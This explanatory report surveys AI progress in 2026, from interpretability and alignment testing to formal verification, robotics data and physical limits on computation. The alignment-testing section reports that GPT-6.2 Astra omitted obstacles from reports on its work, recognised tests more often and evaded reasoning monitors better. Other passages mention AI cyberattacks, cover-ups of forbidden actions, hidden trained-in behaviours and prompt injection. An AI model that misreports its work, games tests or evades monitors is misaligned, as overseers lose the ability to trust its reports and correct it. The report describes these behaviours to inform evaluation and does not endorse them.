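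These results make single neurons easier to describe, but they are still far from explaining a whole model. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could be right, just as someone can know most of the words in a book without following its argument.

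Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in one model, and a second AI system could then use them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to recognise among random passages than among passages about other American states.

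Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised parts, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests researchers can ignore most neurons at any given moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models to find out how the result depends on model size.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
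|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Each doubling in size raised the number needed by about 18% in Granite and 58% in Gemma 3. An explanation of a single token in the largest Gemma model would have to account for 286,000 neurons, far too many for a person to read. Whether interpretability keeps pace will therefore depend on whether AI agents can do most of the explaining and people can check their explanations.

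Partial understanding already has practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Neurons were usually worse than purpose-built classifiers at detecting harmful text, although they needed no labelled examples. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for removing dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

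*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including AI systems' cyberattacks on people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The shift suggests that the team does not expect full understanding soon enough to meet these needs, though it may still be possible.

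### Alignment tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

Alignment tests examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend, especially when it could gain by doing otherwise. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests, it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on its work. Extra instructions in the company's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

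*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI found the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules) and adjusted them before release. The new models were also the most capable at cybersecurity that OpenAI had released.

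A model that recognises tests can get a misleading score even if nobody intended it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it treats as real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 5.5% of them. If a later version recognises 90%, the figure falls to 1.9%. The score improves almost threefold, although behaviour in real use is the same. Cheating, which METR found in its capability tests, makes a model look more able rather than safer.

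GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, but this does not prove that it behaved better because of that recognition. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as evidence of losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. His inference is reasonable but untested, and to check it researchers would need to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, where monitoring also has limits. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

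### Proofs that software is secure

Formal verification avoids the problem of attackers who adapt by replacing tests with a mathematical proof. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves that the program always satisfies it. A small, trusted program called a proof checker examines every step of the proof. Although no method can settle every question about every program, engineers can prove many useful properties of particular programs.

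A proof can cover far more cases than a test. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A proof can show that none of them makes the program crash, which means attackers cannot find an unusual input that does.

Formal verification has been difficult because it takes so much labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years to verify. The proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of program code, which works out to about 435 lines of verified code per person-year.

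Proof writing suits language models because proofs can be checked. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's false statements do little harm in this task, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that Claude could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

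By October 2026, Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

The proofs cover less than the number of libraries might suggest. For one library for RISC-V chips, they show that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This result applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, and it does not show that the library calculates the right answers. The seL4 proof was much broader because it showed that the code does what its specification requires. Dividing 20 person-years by the time Claude needed for one library would therefore exaggerate the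 speed-up, though the saving in expert labour is clearly large.

A proof also depends on its specification and its assumptions about the hardware being correct. A payment program could be free of memory errors and still send money to the wrong account, because nobody had specified who should receive it. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part as AI takes over the proofs.

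This is also why nobody can yet prove that a language model will resist prompt injection. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but they can't define exactly which sentences in an email an assistant should obey. The software around the model is easier to specify. For example, engineers could prove that a mail program never sends a file until its user has approved the recipient, and that guarantee would hold even if an attacker controlled the assistant.

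## Theories of why some fields advance faster

Language models learned to write proofs quickly, partly because a proof checker rejects a bad proof at once. No machine can judge a research plan, or a robot's grip on a wet glass, so easily. Ease of checking is one common explanation of why some fields improve by a few per cent a year and others double within months. Other explanations concern how a technology's parts interact, how much training data exists, how long a skill took to evolve in animals, and how much research a field receives.

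### Interacting parts

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives a technology's rate of improvement from how its parts depend on one another. In the model, engineers repeatedly pick a part at random and try a new version of it. This gives random new costs to that part and the parts that depend on it, d parts in all. The engineers keep the new version only if the total cost of those d parts falls.

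If a part affects no others (d = 1) and its new versions are equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a new version is cheaper equals the present cost, c. A cheaper version saves c/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c × c/2. This gives dc/dt = −c²/2, where t is the number of attempts. Improvements become rarer and smaller as the cost falls. In the long run, the cost is proportional to 1/t, so doubling the number of attempts halves the cost.

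When a change affects d parts, their new costs must add up to less than the old total, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to c^d. The expected saving is then proportional to c^(d+1). McNerney and colleagues also include a number γ, which is higher when good versions of a single part are harder to find. The result is

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

With γ = 1, the effect of d is large:

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost from 1,000 times as many attempts |
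|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many | 32-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many | 10-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many | 4-fold |

The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate. It only lengthens the slow period at the start.

In real designs, parts differ in how many others they affect. Engineers can make a part cheaper by changing it or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest change is the one that involves the fewest parts. The part whose easiest change involves the most parts eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call the number of parts in that change the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the formula.

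A programmer who rewrites a sorting routine without changing how other code calls it affects only that routine, so d, the number of parts a change affects, is 1. A designer who puts a stronger motor into a robot's finger also has to reinforce the gears, thicken the finger, protect the touch sensors from heat and retune the control program, so d is 5. With these illustrative values, a thousandfold increase in attempts could improve the first technology a thousandfold and the second only fourfold. Moving the motors to the forearm removes some of these links between parts, but the cables then needed to move the fingers create new ones.

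The model also predicts how steady progress will be. Progress is steady when many parts are equally hard to improve, because their ups and downs average out, but when one part is much harder than the rest, long pauses alternate with sudden jumps. A lack of past progress in robot hands is therefore weak evidence that they won't improve.

The formula fits the measured rates only because γd* can take any value. In Lafond and colleagues' data, costs fell by 44% per doubling of production for transistors, 23% for solar modules and 5% for wind turbines, which would make γd* about 1.2, 2.7 and 13.5. A proper test would calculate d* from engineers' diagrams of each design and compare it with the cost record. McNerney and colleagues proposed such a test but warned that γ is hard to measure separately. The best independent support is that software, which engineers can divide into nearly separate parts,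 dominates the fastest-improving patent domains.

Neural networks have improved faster than almost anything else, even though changing one weight can affect almost every output, which makes d enormous. This is probably because the training procedure calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, whereas McNerney and colleagues assume blind trial and error in their model. They acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than their formula predicts.

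The formula also implies that if the total number of attempts grows at a rate r, the cost falls at a rate of about r/(γd*). A laboratory that makes the same number of attempts every year doubles its first-year total by the end of the second year, but the next doubling takes two more years and the one after that takes four, so its progress slows. Exponential progress needs exponentially more attempts, which is easiest in fields where making and scoring each attempt takes few resources.

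### Cheap checking

The number of attempts one checker can score in a year varies enormously. The times below for the program, the freelance project and the research direction are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Task | Time to make or score an attempt | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Short program, tested by a computer | 1 second | 32 million |
| Garment, folded by Sunday's robot without a break | 2 minutes 19 seconds | 227,000 |
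| Freelance project, judged by a person | 1 hour | 2,000 |
| Research direction, judged by its results | 1 year | 1 |

A developer can buy more computers to test programs in parallel, but adding judges or robots costs far more. The laundry row also shows that easy checking is not enough for fast progress. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded, but the robot still needs two minutes to fold it.

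High reliability is even harder to check. By the 3/n rule, showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million attempts without a failure. A computer could run that many one-second tests in about five weeks, while a single laundry robot would need 13 years. This is partly why the last few nines of reliability take so long in driving and robotics, and why companies need large fleets to measure them.

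The timing of AI's recent acceleration supports this explanation. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which learn largely from tasks with checkable answers, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. However, reasoning models also use more computing power per answer, and one of those three measures consists entirely of mathematics.

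Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They have begun testing whether agents can conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the leading agents' papers. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to open-ended research because, as Newsroom America notes, the value of a new research direction may take a long time to become clear.

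The rejected papers show that agents are weak at this work now, but a single round of tests cannot show that the gap is growing. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. His examples include:

- **Philosophical arguments.** Experts scored more than a thousand arguments for a test by the non-profit Redwood Research. AI models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and on the trend since 2023 the models would match human experts in the first half of 2028.
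- **Research taste.** One test measures how efficiently a model designs experiments, by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.
- **Legal work.** On a test of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

These results make it hard to argue that open-ended skills have stalled. But test answers have to be marked, so all three tests measure the more checkable part of each skill. A model can learn to judge existing arguments as experts do without being able to come up with a good new one. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

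Todd also disputes the mechanism. He regards verifiability as a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks, only more slowly. Models also apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to other tasks. If he is right, slow checking delays progress by a few years but doesn't limit how far it can go. The evidence so far fits a delay better than a limit, although little of it covers work whose results take years to judge.

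### The 100,000-year data gap

Cheap checking helps only if a system can learn from its attempts, and most robots cannot yet make enough useful ones. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimated how much training data they lack. Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. His calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the text and images used to train a large vision-language model into the time a person would need to read or view them. The answer is about 100,000 years.
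2. Measure the largest reported set of robot data the same way. It contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. At that rate of collection, robots would need 100,000 years to gather as much data as the language model had.

Llama 3's training text came to roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 84,000 years to finish it.

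The conclusion depends most on the assumption that robot data will keep accumulating at one year of data per calendar year. If the amount collected each year doubled, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, although robot models already use knowledge from the web. An hour of reading may not be worth the same as an hour of robot data. In Sunday's tests, a well-chosen eighth of the data produced better results than a random half. The 100,000-year figure therefore measures how scarce robot data are but does not predict when robots will become generally useful.

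Goldberg considers four ways to close the gap. One is remote operation, which precisely records every movement but takes at least an hour of skilled work for each hour of data.

Simulation can produce any amount of data, but it works better for walking than for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many recordings of people cooking and folding clothes. But a flat image does not directly show exactly how the fingers move in three dimensions or how hard they press. Even if this information could be extracted perfectly, the videos would supply at most about a third of the 100,000 years, and less in practice because most of them do not show people handling objects.

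Goldberg prefers data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would amount to about 1,500 years of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. Each company can use its data to improve its machines and extend them to related tasks, such as stacking packages.

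Household robots have no comparable way to start collecting data. If the roughly 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 all worked 20 hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of data in about seven and a half years. But customers will not buy robots for housework until the robots can do it, and sorting packages gives robots little data on tasks such as buttoning a shirt. Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell before they have enough data to learn everything. He has a commercial interest in this approach, though Waymo's growth supports it.

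### Could general models bypass the gap?

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (ameliakmichael, FAI, 2026) argues that general AI models might make much of this data unnecessary. Robot models currently gain little from each new general model, because the small vision-language models inside them already recognise objects and understand instructions well enough. But sufficiently capable general models could control robots themselves, build much more accurate simulations, work out the missing movements in existing videos or invent better training methods. Robotics could then improve suddenly, and forecasts based on the growth of robot data would miss it.

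The essay *Robot-Use Agents* argues that the newest models have begun to overcome old objections about slow responses and poor spatial reasoning. Anthropic's tests partly support this. Its models have improved most consistently when they give high-level commands and a separate, already trained program handles the movements. They have improved less consistently at controlling robots directly, and some new models are no better at this than their predecessors.

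That pattern weakens the case for a complete bypass, because someone still has to train the program that handles the movements. A general model could reduce the need for data about what to do with a glass, but the robot would still need data about how to hold it. The leapfrog argument's proponent also concedes that coding agents have not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which may mean that progress requires more data from the real world. One company, Figure, has used only video of people to train a robot to navigate, but it recorded that video specially, and the robot's basic movements came from remote operation and simulation.

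### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an older explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Hans Moravec's argument starts from evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die before they reproduced. Natural selection has therefore refined these skills so thoroughly that people use them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because they are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

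The paradox predicted the broad pattern of the next four decades well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI now writes long programs, while robots still struggle to handle keys and cables. The paradox also explains why robot acrobatics mislead viewers. For people, a somersault is much harder than setting a table, so viewers may assume that a robot that can do the first can also do the second.

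The theory that older skills are harder to reproduce works much less well within the groups of old and recent skills than between them. Walking is far older than the fine use of fingers, but robots learned to walk well first. Recognising objects is ancient too, yet neural networks rivalled people on a standard photo-labelling test by the mid-2010s. Among recent skills, computers played chess at a high level decades before they could hold a conversation.

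The time evolution took to produce a skill is weak evidence of how long engineers will take. Evolution had to build eyes and limbs out of living cells, through small changes that each had to be useful, while engineers can use wheels, laser scanners and millions of labelled photographs. The age of a skill is probably better evidence of how much information it requires than of how hard that information is to get. Photographs made the information easy to get for vision, and simulation did the same for walking, but nothing has yet done so for touch.

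### Money and the speed of experiments

Another explanation is that fast fields receive more research, but Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a field explained only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. Patents are a crude measure of effort, though the formula from McNerney and colleagues suggests why the link between effort and improvement could be weak. In a field where γd* is 5, doubling the cumulative number of attempts lowers costs by only 13%.

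Spending more money does not shorten every experiment. A robot finger that has to survive ten million grips takes nearly four months to test at one grip a second. An engineer can test a hundred designs side by side, but has to wait until the tests end to use the results in the next design. Testing under extra heat or force saves time, though it may cause faults that would never occur in normal use. A software developer, by contrast, can run, fix and rerun a program many times in an afternoon.

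### AI that does research

AI can now do research work, most easily in fields where experiments run on computers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

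The most detailed outside estimate of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with the company's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

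| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main result | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

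Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. The "twice as fast" figure also compares gains in index points, so it is accurate only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, where AI was already improving fastest.

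METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without unreleased models, the results could be read as showing a single jump in 2026 rather than a lasting acceleration.

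Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes progress to growing compute and better algorithms. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the old rate and its growth has not changed, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the output of ideas grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

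Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure but weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Cotra's calculation also gives anyone who finds a tenfold gain in labour implausible a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace.

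METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while later ones speed them up. Anthropic's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the company redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The same help would speed up robotics much less. Suppose design and programming take 30% of the time needed to develop a robot hand, and building and testing take the rest. If AI makes design and programming ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.37 times as fast. Better simulation could increase the speedup by replacing some physical tests.

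### Where the explanations disagree

Most of these explanations make the same predictions about theorem proving and manipulation, so neither case can show which explanation is right. Other skills are better test cases.

| Skill | Cheap checking predicts | Data predict | Moravec's paradox predicts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Judging research ideas | Slow | Fast | Fast | Behind, but improving |
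| Recognising objects in photos | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast once labelled photos were plentiful |
| Walking | Fast | Fast, using simulation | Slow | Fast |
| Handling varied objects | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow, except for a few tasks such as folding |

Research judgement is the best test of the theory that AI advances faster where results are easy to check. Models have read millions of papers and reviews, and the skill is recent in evolutionary terms, so only the difficulty of checking gives a reason to expect models to lag in it. If they catch up on the trend Todd describes, ease of checking matters less than Kapoor and colleagues think.

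Robot hands offer a way to test whether progress is slow because of a lack of data or because of design complexity. Sunday's experiment showed that a lack of data was the main obstacle to folding clothes in unfamiliar conditions. If more data produces similar gains on tasks that require moving an object within the hand, hardware was not the bottleneck there either. If success levels off until someone builds a better hand, the complexity of the hand's interacting parts is the more likely cause of slow progress.

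Goldberg and Richard Sutton disagree about how to build the software. Goldberg favours separate modules, because engineers can test, repair and replace each one independently. McNerney and colleagues would also use modules to reduce design complexity. Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that learn from data and computing power eventually beat systems built on human expertise. Goldberg accepts this for the long run but expects modules to work better for the next few years.

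## Limits set by mathematics and physics

More data or faster tests can speed up a field that lacks them, but no amount of effort can remove a limit set by a mathematical proof or a law of physics. Each such limit depends on assumptions, though, and engineers can often get a useful result by changing the task so that one of those assumptions no longer holds.

### Undecidable questions about programs

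In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends Turing's result on the halting problem to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as leaking a password. For any program P, one could write a new program that silently runs P and then leaks a password. It would leak the password only if P stops, so a perfect leak checker would also solve the halting problem.

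Both proofs assume a checker that handles every possible program, always finishes and is never wrong. If one of these requirements is dropped, useful checkers are possible. For example, a checker can reject all unsafe programs if it may also reject some safe ones. Engineers can also write a program in a form that makes it easier to prove correct.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular AI system. A neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so in principle a computer could check them all. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

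### The no-free-lunch theorems

According to the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a system has to learn one of the 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs. Once it has seen the right answers for six inputs, four rules remain possible. For each of the last two inputs, two of these rules give 0 and two give 1. If all rules are equally likely, any method's prediction is right half the time.

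The no free lunch theorems treat all possible rules as equally likely, but most possible rules look like random noise, and real problems do not. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost all long sequences are incompressible, meaning that no much shorter program can produce them. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one sequence in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Images, language and movement are far more regular than that, and the paper argues that neural networks are well suited to their kinds of regularity. The theorems rule out learning without any assumptions, but they do not rule out a single system that learns most of the tasks people care about.

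### Theorems on unavoidable false answers

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model gives false answers in some possible world. They number the models and the questions, then define the right answer to question i as something other than model i's answer. Every model is then wrong at least once. If they instead make the right answer to question i differ from the answers of all models up to number i, every model is wrong infinitely often.

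The proof defines the right answers by a computable rule constructed to contradict the models. It also assumes that a model learns only from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover models with outside help, such as a database, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

A model can also be wrong infinitely often and still be right almost always. It could fail on every question longer than a million words and answer all shorter ones correctly, and no user would ever notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as desired. The proof assumes no pattern in the right answers, so the amount of data needed could be astronomical. Neither theorem predicts the error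 rate of a real model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, do derive a minimum rate, for models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The misclassification rate is how often the model is wrong when used as a checker that accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. A model that rarely produced false statements would make a good checker. For facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, no checker can do well without the data, so the model must produce errors.

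For such facts, the minimum error rate is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. This share is a standard estimate, due to Turing, of the chance that the next fact has not appeared in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result does not explain every false answer. Models also invent references to publications, although most publications appear in the data many times.

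Further training can break the assumption of good calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates and that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for that response.

A model that declines to answer some questions to avoid errors also gives fewer right answers. In one experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

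In some areas of mathematics, any program that always finishes must wrongly answer or decline some questions that have a provable answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that must answer "yes" to every provable statement of arithmetic and "no" to every disprovable one, but may decline all others. No program that always finishes can do this, because its "yes" answers would provide a computable way to separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have proved that none exists. A program could search for proofs and disproofs in turn and eventually settle every statement of either kind, but it would run forever on the rest. The limit disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic without multiplication. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real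 models are wrong.

### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with error e₀ reaches the largest tolerable error, E, after

d × log₂(E/e₀) days

Suppose that the error in a wind speed forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 metres per second.

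| Starting error (metres per second) | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 days |
| 0.1 | 12.6 days |
| 0.01 | 19.3 days |
| 0.001 | 25.9 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same 6.6 days. Exponential progress in instruments therefore produces only linear progress in forecasts.

In the real atmosphere, each improvement probably adds less than the one before, because the smallest errors grow fastest. If each tenfold improvement added half as many days as the one before (6.6, then 3.3, then 1.7), all future improvements together would add less than 13.2 days. The "butterfly effect", in its strict sense, is this finite limit on forecasting, which is conventionally estimated at about two weeks.

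AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of forecast accuracy, with a tiny fraction of the computing power (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026). They learned from about 40 years of weather records, although an older estimate put the data needed at around 10³⁰ years. But they do not reproduce the butterfly effect. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but they grow slowly in AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four recent AI models, although errors did spread correctly from small weather patterns to large ones.

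Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast features. A model can then learn how clouds usually affect large weather systems without reproducing the rapid growth of errors in individual clouds. They tested this with versions of Pangu-Weather that step the forecast forward by different amounts of time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. However, the researchers found the same trade-off in a simplified mathematical system where they could control the data given to the models.

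AI has improved forecasts within the two-week range, but slow error growth in an AI model is not evidence that the atmosphere itself is more predictable. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week limit more directly, reporting skilful forecasts of past weather at least 33 days ahead. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions based on how the weather had turned out, which a forecaster could not do in advance. The adjusted conditions helped a second model less, which suggests that the adjustments partly compensated for the first model's errors.

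Forecasters can work around the limit by predicting averages and probabilities. They can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though they cannot forecast rain there on a particular day three months ahead. Robots can avoid long predictions by observing their surroundings frequently. A robot folding a shirt does not need to predict every crease a minute ahead if its cameras capture the cloth many times a second.

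### The minimum energy of a calculation

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. At 27°C, the minimum heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

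NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second for a 100-megawatt data centre built with its Vera Rubin system. Each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or about 25 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. But that ratio greatly overstates how much more efficient chips could become. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that one operation takes 30 to 3,000 transistor switches, each of which needs far more energy than the minimum to be reliable. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy.

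| Process | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 27°C (Landauer minimum) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching one transistor reliably, at best | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One four-bit operation on the best possible conventional chip | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One four-bit operation in the NVIDIA data centre | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

By these figures, conventional chips could become about 340 times as efficient. Some of the data centre's power runs its cooling and networks, so the chips themselves are somewhat closer to the limit. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors. At that pace, a 340-fold gain would take about 23 years. Their estimate of the limit could easily be off by a factor of five, which would move the date by six years, but even the earlier date is well beyond the medium term.

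The calculation assumes that a chip loses the energy stored in a transistor whenever it switches. Reversible computing would recover most of that energy and avoid erasing bits, but it would require substantially redesigning the chips. Better algorithms are an easier way to reduce energy use, because the limit applies to each erased bit and a better algorithm can reach the same answer while erasing fewer bits.

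### Batteries and working hours

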